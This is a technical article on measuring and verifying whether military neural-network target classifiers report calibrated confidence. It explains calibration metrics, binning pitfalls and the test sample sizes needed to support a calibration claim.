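# Verifying That Military Neural Network Classifiers Report Calibrated Confidence

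## What calibrated confidence means for a military classifier

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns the object in an image to one class from a fixed list. Armed forces can use such programs to pick out vehicles in drone video, satellite photographs and radar images. Along with the label, the program usually outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, so a report might read "missile launcher, 0.95". The label is true if the object is a missile launcher, but it is less obvious what would make the 0.95 true, since the object either is a launcher or isn't.

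A confidence of 0.95 is usually considered right if about 95 percent of the labels the classifier reports at that confidence are correct. A classifier is calibrated if this match holds at every level of confidence. If only 70 percent of the labels reported at 0.95 are correct, the classifier is overconfident, and anyone who relies on the reported confidence faces six times the 5 percent risk of error they expect. Checking calibration requires a set of cases whose true labels have been established by other means, because inspecting the network can't show whether its reported confidence matches its accuracy.

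### From scores to confidences

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. With n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, the value for class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The program reports the class with the largest value, and that value is the confidence.

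Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 6.0 for missile launcher, 3.0 for truck and 0.1 for tank. The softmax formula takes their exponentials, which are about 403, 20 and 1.1, and divides each by their sum, about 425, so the confidence for launcher is 0.95. Doubling every logit keeps launcher in first place but raises its confidence to 0.998, while halving the original logits lowers it to 0.78. All three versions of the network would label every image identically, and the softmax formula applies equally well to each. The outputs add up to 1 only because the formula divides by the sum, which is why *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) calls them "pseudoprobabilities". The formula also divides that total among only the listed classes, so this network would label a combine harvester as a launcher, a truck or a tank, possibly with high confidence.

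Networks commonly learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for each training image is minus the logarithm of the value the network gives the true class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this loss is lowest, in expectation, exactly when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the image. Softmax outputs would therefore be calibrated with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. But training sets are finite, and once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. For example, raising the confidence in a correct label from 0.95 to 0.998 cuts that image's loss from 0.051 to 0.002. Training keeps favouring higher confidence whether or not the network will do as well on new images. Benchmark experiments have found this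 kind of overconfidence, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) treats the confidences of off-the-shelf classifiers as unreliable by default.

### A claim about many cases

The definition that Guo and colleagues used is still the working one, for instance in *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

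The equation means that labels given confidence p should be correct with probability p. Of 100 labels given confidence 0.8, we would expect 80 to be correct. No finite test can check the equation exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a given value, such as 0.9513, may occur once or never. Testers therefore group neighbouring values into bins, then plot the share of correct labels in each bin (a reliability diagram) or average the gaps between that share and the bin's average confidence (the expected calibration error).

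The definition does not apply to a single prediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), written at the British defence company QinetiQ, gives the example of two predictions that both receive a confidence of 0.7. If the first is wrong and the second is right, the confidence was off by 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 could match a single outcome, but 0.7 exactly matches a group of ten predictions of which seven are right. An analyst who learns that a reported "missile launcher, 0.95" was a fuel truck has found a wrong label but has not shown that the classifier is miscalibrated, because about one in twenty reports at that confidence should be wrong.

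Calibration is also an average, so it can hide poor calibration on some inputs. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the common definitions are marginal, meaning they pool all inputs that receive the same confidence and guarantee nothing about any particular input. For example, a classifier might issue 1,000 reports at 0.95 confidence, 800 of them on vehicles in the open and 200 on vehicles under camouflage nets. If 792 of the first group and 158 of the second are correct, the total is 950 and the classifier passes, even though its labels are right only 79 percent of the time under the nets. Pooling can also hide a poorly calibrated "missile launcher" label behind a well-calibrated "truck" label, which is the reason to check each reported label separately (class-conditional calibration).

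The letter P in the definition conceals a further condition. It is a probability over some distribution of cases, as *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) spells out, and a different distribution can make the same number false. Take a classifier that reports "missile launcher, 0.95" for 19 percent of the launchers it processes and for 1 percent of the trucks. Run it first on a test collection with equal numbers of each, then over an area where one vehicle in twenty is a launcher:

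| | Launchers present | Trucks present | Launchers reported as "launcher, 0.95" | Trucks reported as "launcher, 0.95" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test collection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Area of operations | 100 | 1,900 | 19 | 19 | 50% |

The network and the appearance of the vehicles are identical in both rows. Only the prevalence of launchers has changed, yet the reported 0.95 has gone from accurate to correct no more than half the time. Differences in prevalence this large do occur in engineering data. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of fault classifiers for a space rocket, uses one to illustrate how a changed class mix affects calibration. Failures made up 75 percent of the cases used to calibrate the classifier and 14 percent of a second test set. A claim that a classifier is calibrated is therefore incomplete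 unless it specifies the vehicle types, their rough proportions, the sensor and the kind of terrain.

### Accuracy and "calibrated trust"

Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of all labels, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it for machine learning. Calibration is a separate property, and either can be good while the other is bad. The three networks with doubled, original and halved logits have identical accuracy, but at most one of them can be calibrated on a given population. A program that ignores the image and always reports "truck, 0.95" is perfectly calibrated in the area of operations above, where 95 percent of the vehicles are trucks. It is also 95 percent accurate, but it will never find a launcher. Calibration does not measure whether a classifier can tell one vehicle from another,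 so Lane presents calibration metrics as a complement to accuracy metrics, and a buyer needs both.

Defense documents also use the phrase "calibrated trust", which has another meaning, roughly that a person relies on a system as much as its abilities warrant and no more. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists it as an area for testing alongside human-systems integration and human-machine teaming. In 2023, the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Carnegie Mellon University's 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, acknowledged that no established standards existed for measuring such trust.

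*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the center's work. The US Army researchers collected questionnaires, focus-group discussions and video from 114 soldiers at events ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot. A factor analysis of one version of the questionnaire gave results odd enough that the researchers doubted whether it cleanly measured trust. Studying soldiers in this way is hard, whereas checking a classifier's calibration requires only a file of its reported confidences and a file of true labels.

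Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust are related. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, as quoted by Mezzacappa and colleagues, lists "algorithm confidence metrics" under warfighter trust, presumably because soldiers rely partly on the numbers they see on a screen. But an experienced operator may have learned to read a given system's 0.95 as "probably", and so have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated classifier, while a new operator may distrust a well-calibrated one. The autonomous systems guidebook treats trust as a feature of people and trustworthiness as a feature of systems that testers can measure more objectively, so calibrated confidence belongs with trustworthiness.

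### Who uses the number and who has to check it

The harm from miscalibrated confidence depends on how the confidence is used. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists intelligence and surveillance as a leading application, in which software searches large volumes of sensor data for possible threats. An analyst may use confidence only to decide which detections to look at first. In that case only the ranking matters, so a classifier that reports 0.99 where it should report 0.80 does no harm as long as it still ranks the detections more likely to be correct higher. Calibration begins to matter when the analyst uses confidence to decide where to stop looking. If confidence is calibrated, 200 detections at 0.95 should include about 10 errors, but if only 80% of them are correct, they will include about 40.

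A commander uses the confidence value itself to decide whether to strike, wait or send a second sensor, weighing how likely the label is to be wrong against the consequences of an error. A weapon may also use the value without human judgment, by comparing it with an engagement threshold, the confidence above which the system may treat an object as a target. If designers set the threshold at 0.95 because they expect one in twenty labels at that confidence to be wrong, but one in five is actually wrong, the weapon will attack wrong objects at that confidence four times as often as they planned.

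Human oversight offers limited protection against miscalibrated confidence, because an operator with seconds to decide cannot work out that a classifier reporting 0.95 confidence is right only 80% of the time. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes systems where a human must approve each recommendation, systems where a human monitors and can step in, and systems that run without either. It also warns, using missile defense as its example, that operators with very little time may trust the machine blindly or refuse to trust it at all.

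Most of the people who need the confidence figure verified do not use it themselves. Buyers need an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition that the delivered system must meet. The National Academies describe developmental testing as the stage at which the Air Force examines a system's compliance with contractual requirements. Government testers need a claim precise enough to be disproved by experiment. Legal reviewers must judge whether forces can use the weapon within the law of war, which depends partly on how often it will mistake a civilian truck for a launcher. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. According to the department's release on the directive, a weapon must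 also have demonstrated its performance under realistic conditions. False confidence undermines the human judgment that the directive is meant to protect, because it gives operators a wrong estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right.

### Training data, test data and the field

Developers divide their labelled images into training, validation and test data. The network learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data during development to choose settings and to catch a network that has merely memorised its examples. They hold back the test data until the end, when they use them to judge the finished classifier. (Pentagon documents also use "validation" in an older sense, to mean checking that a model represents the real world well enough for its intended use.) Calibration on the training data is nearly useless as evidence, because training has already driven up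 the network's confidence on those images. An independent test set that the developer has never seen gives much better evidence, and the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls for test data that played no part in training.

Even a clean test set supports claims only about cases like those it contains. Dataset shift is a difference between the conditions of a classifier's training or testing and the conditions of its use, such as a new season, a steeper viewing angle, fresh paint, or a change in prevalence like the one in the table. The methods Guo and colleagues tested for correcting a network's confidences assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, but the National Academies say it is certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty of verifying military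 classifiers, and collecting more data only partly solves the problem. The cases that matter most have the fewest labelled examples, because missile launchers are rare, adversaries hide them, and few reports have confidences close to an engagement threshold.

Several kinds of evidence help establish whether a classifier's confidence is calibrated. Statistical theory gives the number of labelled cases needed to support a calibration claim. Benchmark experiments on public image collections and laboratory experiments with radar images of vehicles show how confidence behaves when conditions change in known ways. Tests with decoys, camouflage and deliberately altered images show how an opponent can affect it. Decision analysis identifies the range where an error in confidence would change the decision to engage. Field trials and operations provide data from real conditions, though often without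 reliable true labels. Independent tests on data held by the government guard against a developer having fitted the classifier, knowingly or not, to the test data.

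## Measuring calibration on labelled test data

Measuring calibration on a labelled test set is mostly sorting and counting. Suppose a classifier makes 100 detections in images whose contents the testers know, and happens to report only three levels of confidence:

| Reported confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
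| 0.55 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions against the reported confidence. If the classifier were calibrated, all three points here would lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. The points for 0.95 and 0.75 lie below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident at those confidence levels. The point for 0.55 lies slightly above it.

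For a real network, each point stands for a bin of neighbouring confidences, such as 0.9 to 1.0. Lane advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence, not at its centre. If the detections in the top bin have an average confidence of 0.99 and 96 percent of them are correct, a point drawn at the bin's centre, 0.95, makes an overconfident classifier look slightly underconfident. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many detections each bin holds. Testers therefore often draw a histogram of the confidences underneath.

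The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin m holds Nₘ of the N detections, with average confidence cₘ and share correct aₘ, then

ECE = Σₘ (Nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

For the 100 detections this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the reported confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. For high-risk uses Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the worst bin instead. The maximum calibration error is

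MCE = maxₘ |aₘ − cₘ|

which is 0.10 here. Neither formula keeps the sign of the gap, so a report of ECE or MCE should also give the direction of the error.

### Checking each label separately

Suppose the classifier labels 50 of the 60 detections at 0.95 "truck" and the other 10 "launcher". If 47 of the truck labels are correct, their accuracy is 0.94, just 0.01 below the reported confidence. If 4 of the launcher labels are correct, their accuracy is 0.40, which is 0.55 below it. A commander who reads "launcher, 0.95" expects the label to be wrong 5% of the time, but it is wrong 60% of the time. The ECE of 0.08 does not reveal this error because launchers make up only a tenth of the detections.

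Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that the usual definition of calibration conditions on too little. A classifier never reports a confidence without a label, so the person reading the report wants to know how often that label is correct at that confidence. They call the stricter property top-label calibration, and it is what class-conditional calibration requires:

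P(correct | label = k, confidence = p) = p, for every label k and every p

In their extreme example, a classifier reports 0.6 for every case. It gives half the cases one label and is right for 20 percent of them, and it gives the rest another label and is right for all of them. Its overall accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is zero, but the confidence is off by 0.4 for both labels.

A milder version of this occurs in practice. Gupta and Ramdas tested a common image network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Among labels with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the overall share correct matched the average confidence almost exactly, but labels of one class were correct about 20 percent of the time and those of another about 90 percent. Those two figures probably rest on few photographs, since nearly 92 percent of all cases fell in the top bin. There, the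 gap between average confidence and the share correct was about 0.01 overall and 0.05 for one class. Across four networks, the ECE computed label by label was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

Computing ECE for each label and then averaging does not always help, though. In the launcher example, the trucks contribute 0.5 × 0.01 and the launchers 0.1 × 0.55, for a total of 0.06, the same as the top bin contributed before the split. Separating the labels raises the average only when some labels are overconfident and others underconfident at the same confidence. Here both are overconfident, so the launcher problem shows only if the testers report the launcher figure separately.

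The choice of measure can also make a correction look more effective than it is. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) applied a simple form of recalibration, which adjusts a trained classifier's confidences using labelled data, to a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, a drop of 78 percent, while the class-conditional version fell from 0.224 to 0.181, a drop of 19 percent. Small bins inflate the second pair of numbers somewhat, but a developer who reported only the first pair would badly mislead a buyer about the improvement.

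### The values behind the label

The softmax values for the classes that a network does not report can matter too. A vehicle reported as "truck, 0.70" might have a launcher value of 0.25. Classwise calibration requires that about a quarter of the vehicles with that launcher value be launchers, whatever label the classifier reported:

P(true class = k | pₖ = q) = q, for every class k and every q

Above 0.5, classwise and top-label calibration are the same check, because a class with more than half the total probability must be the reported label. Classwise calibration also checks the lower values, which is useful for estimating how many objects labelled "truck" are actually launchers.

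Full multiclass calibration is stricter still. It requires the whole list of values to be right at once:

P(true class = k | p₁ = q₁, …, pₙ = qₙ) = qₖ, for every class k and every list q₁ to qₙ

The difference shows up when a user combines classes, for instance to ask whether an object is any kind of military vehicle. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that each class can be calibrated while their sum is not. Suppose a test set contains 300 images in three groups of 100, and the network gives the same values to every image in a group:

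| Group | Launcher: value / true number | Tank: value / true number | Truck: value / true number | Bus: value / true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 / 30 | 0.4 / 30 | 0.2 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| B | 0.4 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 10 | 0.4 / 40 |
| C | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 50 | 0.2 / 10 | 0.4 / 40 |

Every class passes the classwise check. For example, 200 images have a launcher value of 0.4, and 80 of them show launchers. But a user who adds the launcher and tank values in group A gets a 0.8 probability of a military vehicle, when only 60 of the group's 100 images show one.

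Full calibration would rule this out, but hardly anyone has enough labelled cases to test for it. Cutting each value into tenths divides the possible lists of values into 100 cells for three classes, 1,750 for five and more than 92,000 for ten, and each cell needs its own labelled cases. Gopalan and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this growth, because even telling a perfectly calibrated classifier from a badly calibrated one takes a number of cases exponential in the number of classes. They propose a weaker measure that still covers every combination of classes and needs far fewer cases. A military buyer would probably find it simpler to name the two or three combinations that matter, such as "any military vehicle", and check each as if it were a single class.

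### The high-confidence tail

Decisions to engage depend mainly on high confidences, so testers can restrict the check to detections above a threshold t. If Nₜ detections have confidence of at least t, and yᵢ is 1 when the label of detection i is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then

tail gap(t) = (1 / Nₜ) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ), summed over detections with confidence cᵢ ≥ t

With t = 0.9, the tail gap is 0.10 for the 100 detections and 0.55 for the launcher labels alone. A positive value means overconfidence. Gopalan and colleagues use a similar expression but average over all cases, including those below the threshold, which would reduce the gap for the 100 detections from 0.10 to 0.06. A requirement therefore has to state which denominator to use, particularly if few detections exceed the threshold.

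A model with a low ECE can still make many confident errors. *CropCop* (2026), a study of a 120-class model that identifies plant diseases, reported an ECE of 1.58 percent on its internal test, but the model made 82 wrong predictions with confidence above 0.95, 18 of them above 0.99. These counts do not show that the model is miscalibrated at high confidence, because even a calibrated model makes some confident errors. If the average confidence of predictions above 0.95 were 0.98, for example, a calibrated model would be expected to make 82 errors in 4,100 such predictions. Testers need both the number of errors and the total number of predictions in the same confidence range.

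### How bins change the answer

ECE depends on where the testers draw the bin boundaries. If they put the detections at 0.75 and 0.55 into one bin, the bin's average confidence is 0.70 and 67.5% of its detections are correct. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.07, although the classifier has not changed, because the overconfidence at 0.75 partly cancels the underconfidence at 0.55. Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it.

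Cancellation is a particular problem at the top of the scale. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 might hold 20 detections at 0.91, all correct, and 20 at 0.99, of which 18 are correct. The average confidence and the share correct are both 0.95, so the gap is zero, yet the detections at 0.99 are wrong ten times as often as they should be. Nixon and colleagues warn that such cancellation can make differences between models hard to interpret, and note that most of a typical network's predictions fall in one or two bins. When the scale is divided into 15 equal bins, a common choice, the last bin holds everything above 0.933. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that 15 bins underestimated the calibration error for some of its networks for this reason.

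Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each, so the share correct in each bin becomes noisier, and the noise itself raises ECE. Some testers place the boundaries so each bin holds the same number of detections, which divides the crowded upper range more finely. Nixon and colleagues found that rankings of recalibration methods were more stable with such bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) takes another approach, increasing the number of bins as long as the share correct keeps rising from each bin to the next.

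The choice of bins affects some tests much more than others. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one season of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), however, found that going from 20 to 50 bins changed ECE only slightly for most methods and did not change their ranking. Segmentation models label every pixel, so they supply far more cases than a season of forecasts. A test with a few dozen launchers is much closer in size to the rain forecasts. Its planners should fix the bins before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer could try several schemes and report the one with the best result.

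### Measures without fixed bins

Very narrow bins do not solve the problem, because ECE can jump when confidences barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a two-case example, adapted here to military vehicles. Suppose half the vehicles are launchers, and a program gives every launcher a launcher probability of 0.501 and every other vehicle 0.499. None of the vehicles at 0.499 are launchers and all of those at 0.501 are, so the ECE is 0.499. If the program gave every vehicle 0.5, the ECE would be zero. An odd number of equal-width bins puts 0.499 and 0.501 in the same middle bin and gives an ECE of zero, while an even number separates them and gives almost 0.5.

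Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the confidences would have to move to become calibrated. If f is the classifier's confidence and g is any perfectly calibrated alternative, the distance to calibration is the smallest possible average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the cases x. In the example it is at most 0.001, because moving every value to 0.5 is enough. Testers usually can't compute this distance exactly from a file of confidences and outcomes, since it depends on which images could receive different values. But they can bound it, because, leaving sampling error aside, it is never more than the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. Wide bins make this bound too loose to certify much. For an ECE of 0.08 with bins 0.1 wide, it is 0.18.

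Smooth calibration error is a closely related quantity that testers can compute. It is

smCE = max over w of |average of w(c) × (y − c)|

where c is the confidence, y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and w assigns each confidence a weight between −1 and 1. The weight must change gradually: between two confidences 0.2 apart, it can change by no more than 0.2. If the weight could jump freely, the largest average would be the ECE itself. For the 100 detections, the best choice is a weight of −1 at 0.95 and 0.75, and −0.8 at 0.55, which gives 0.071. For the program that reports 0.499 and 0.501, the result is about 0.0005. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, developed an algorithm that computes this measure quickly even for large test sets.

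Whether this is an improvement depends on the use. A smooth measure ignores trivial shifts in the third decimal place, which is sensible for comparing networks. But an engagement decision changes abruptly at its threshold, so a weapon may fire at 0.951 and hold at 0.949. An error confined to a narrow range around the threshold adds little to a smooth measure but could still change many decisions. Measures that weight errors by their effect on decisions address this more directly. Smooth calibration error also pools the labels, so it dilutes miscalibration on the launcher label just as ECE does.

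Isotonic reliability curves use bins derived from the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues sort the cases by confidence, treat each as its own bin, and merge neighbouring bins whenever the one with lower confidence has the higher share correct, until the share correct never falls as confidence rises. The 100 detections need no merging, because their shares of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85 already rise. For larger sets, the method removes the arbitrary choice of bins. It also provides bands that show how far a perfectly calibrated classifier's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance.

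Isotonic regression has a weakness in that it assumes higher confidence means higher accuracy. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that the method gives suboptimal results when the true curve does not always rise. This could easily happen with a military classifier, since decoys or unfamiliar vehicles may receive very high confidence. Suppose 92 of 100 labels are correct at 0.90, but only 40 of 50 at 0.99. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and reports 0.88 for both, which hides part of the failure at 0.99. Testers should plot an ordinary binned diagram alongside the curve to catch such dips.

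### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss avoid bins in another way, by scoring each detection separately and averaging:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

log loss = average of −log(c) for correct labels and −log(1 − c) for wrong ones

Both are proper scoring rules: like the loss used in training, they are lowest in expectation when the classifier reports the true probability. To see this for the Brier score, suppose a label is correct with probability q and the classifier reports p. The expected score is

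q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the reported confidence, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If a classifier reports a label with 0.95 confidence but that label is right 85 percent of the time, the error in confidence adds 0.01 to the expected score.

Log loss penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence of a wrong label from 0.95 to 0.999 raises its Brier score from 0.90 to just under 1, but its log loss from 3.0 to 6.9. One wrong label at a confidence of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. This heavier penalty may suit a buyer who fears confident mistakes, although a single mislabelled test image could then decide the result.

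For the 100 detections the log loss is 0.549 and the Brier score is 0.1705. On their own, these numbers say little about calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of a fair coin: a forecast of 0.5 for heads is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.25. The score includes the difficulty of the problem as well as the error in the confidences. A standard decomposition, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced, separates them. Writing a for the overall share correct, here 0.78:

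| Part | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Σₘ (Nₘ / N) × (cₘ − aₘ)² | 0.0070 |
| Resolution | Σₘ (Nₘ / N) × (aₘ − a)² | 0.0081 |
| Uncertainty | a × (1 − a) | 0.1716 |

The Brier score is calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty: 0.0070 − 0.0081 + 0.1716 = 0.1705. Resolution measures how well the confidences separate labels likely to be right from those that aren't, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of labels that are correct. Here it accounts for almost the whole score, and the confidences only weakly distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

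Murphy's formula is exact when the classifier reports a few fixed confidence values, but not when confidence varies within bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring miscalibration as the improvement in score when each confidence is replaced with its value on the isotonic curve. Their method also works for log loss.

### A calibrated classifier can be useless

The program that reports "truck, 0.95" for every vehicle passes even the stricter calibration checks, although it can't distinguish launchers from trucks. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call it the average predictor because it always gives the base rates, here 0.05 for launcher and 0.95 for truck. Its ECE, maximum calibration error and smooth calibration error are all zero. It also satisfies full multiclass calibration, because it gives every vehicle the same two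 probabilities, and 5 percent of the vehicles are launchers and 95 percent are trucks.

The Brier score does not make the problem obvious either. For the question "is this a launcher?", the program scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which looks excellent beside the 0.1705 of the earlier example but is low only because launchers are rare. Resolution does reveal the problem, because it is exactly zero. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) reveals it too. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen launcher receives a higher launcher value than a randomly chosen truck, with ties counted as half. The base-rate program gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

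This also creates a loophole in acceptance tests. A developer whose classifier produced the 100 detections could reduce the ECE from 0.08 to zero by replacing every confidence with 0.78, the overall share correct. The Brier score would hardly change, rising from 0.1705 to 0.1716. No detection would then reach a threshold of 0.95, and an analyst could no longer use confidence to decide which to examine first. The ten launcher labels that originally had a confidence of 0.95 would still be right only four times. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting sharpness, roughly how widely the confidences spread, together with calibration, and reports that calibration curves alone made it hard to compare two popular recalibration methods. An acceptance criterion should likewise set a minimum for AUC, or for the share of launchers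 found, as well as a limit on calibration error.

### What each measure hides

| Measure | Value for the 100 detections | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.08 | Opposite errors within a bin, and large errors on rare labels |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.10 | Whether the worst bin holds three cases or three thousand |
| Top-label gap for launchers at 0.95 | 0.55 | Launchers that the classifier labelled as trucks |
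| Tail gap above 0.9 | 0.10 | Errors just below the threshold, and opposite errors above it |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.071 | Abrupt errors in a narrow range of confidence |
| Brier score | 0.1705 | Whether a poor score comes from bad confidences or hard images |
| Log loss | 0.549 | Whether a handful of confident errors produced most of the score |
| Resolution | 0.0081 | Confidences that are all too high or too low |

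All of these measures also pool different viewing conditions unless the testers separate them. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group on a chosen list. For vehicles the list might include camouflaged vehicles, steep viewing angles and each type of terrain. Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that searches for groups automatically, by splitting each bin into the two sets of images whose accuracy differs most. A buyer who receives only labels and confidences cannot use this method, because it requires the images or features computed from them.

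Every additional split leaves fewer cases in each group. The most alarming number in the table, the 0.55 for launchers, is based on ten detections. If two more of them had been correct, it would have been 0.35.

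## Statistical theory: how many test cases a calibration claim needs

Ten launcher labels reported at 0.95 confidence are enough to refute that confidence if only four are correct. If each label had a 95 percent chance of being right, six or more errors in ten would occur in about three tests in a million. But ten labels could not confirm the 0.95 even if all were correct, because a classifier whose launcher labels are right only 75 percent of the time would still get ten in a row right in about one test out of eighteen.

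Error-free tests are the simplest case. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 correct labels out of 40 the bound is 7.2 percent, so a perfect score on 40 cases leaves open the possibility that one label in fourteen is wrong. A handy approximation is 3/n. Solving for n gives the number of error-free cases needed to confirm a given share correct:

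| Share correct to confirm | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Errors raise the price. If the test produces one error, the three numbers become 93, 473 and about 4,740.

These tests can show that labels are right at least 95 percent of the time, but not that a reported confidence of 0.95 is too low. An honest developer will also usually fail them. A classifier that is right exactly 95 percent of the time gets through 59 cases without an error in only 5 percent of tests, and to have a 90 percent chance of passing it must be right 99.8 percent of the time. Checking for error in both directions requires a confidence interval for the share of labels that are correct. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 73 cases, to within 2 points about 460, and to within 1 point about 1,800.

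### Which cases count

In all these formulas, n counts only the cases that received the label and confidence being checked. The classifier in the earlier example reports "launcher, 0.95" for 19 percent of launchers and 1 percent of trucks. To obtain 299 such reports, testers need about 3,000 vehicles if half are launchers, and about 15,700 if one in twenty is. A test set of several thousand images can therefore be large enough to measure accuracy but still contain too few cases to check the report that matters most.

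The formulas also assume that the cases are independent, and images of the same vehicle are not. If the classifier mistakes a particular fuel truck for a launcher from one angle, it will probably do so again from an angle five degrees away. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the images come in groups of k, and errors within a group have correlation ρ, then n images carry as much information as

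n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a test has 300 correct labels out of 300, from ten images each of 30 launchers. Treating the images as independent gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the error rate. With ρ = 0.5 the 300 images are worth about 55, and the bound is 5.3 percent. An error-free test provides no way to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to compare, so the cautious course is to count vehicles. Thirty vehicles give a bound of 9.5 percent. Vehicles photographed at one site on one day may share errors too, in which case even 30 is generous.

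Video makes the problem worse, since neighbouring frames are almost identical. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) suggests multiplying the number of cases by 1 − ρ when dependence fades by a factor ρ from each case to the next. With ρ = 0.9, a thousand frames would count as a hundred independent ones. That may be optimistic, because if the correlation between errors k frames apart is ρᵏ, the usual formula for the variance of an average gives about 53.

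Checking many labels and conditions raises the chance that at least one check gives the wrong result. If testers make 20 independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a perfectly calibrated classifier will fail at least one of them 64 percent of the time. In error-free testing, each check instead has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a classifier whose error rate is at the limit. Keeping the total chance of a wrong pass at 5 percent over 20 checks roughly doubles the number of cases each check needs, from 59 to 117.

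### Why a calibrated classifier shows a calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) has a problem of its own with small samples, which is that chance alone pushes it up. The share correct in a bin of 20 cases will rarely equal the average confidence exactly, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so a bin that comes out too high by luck cannot offset one that comes out too low. With k cases at confidence c, the average size of the chance gap is about

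√(2c(1 − c) / (πk))

which is 0.08 for 20 cases at 0.75. Spread 200 cases evenly over ten equal bins from 0.5 to 1, and a perfectly calibrated classifier will show an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 cases it will show 0.022, and with 20,000 it will show 0.007. Doubling the number of bins to 20 raises the first figure to 0.10. A developer who reports an ECE of 0.07 on 200 images may have a perfect classifier or a poor one.

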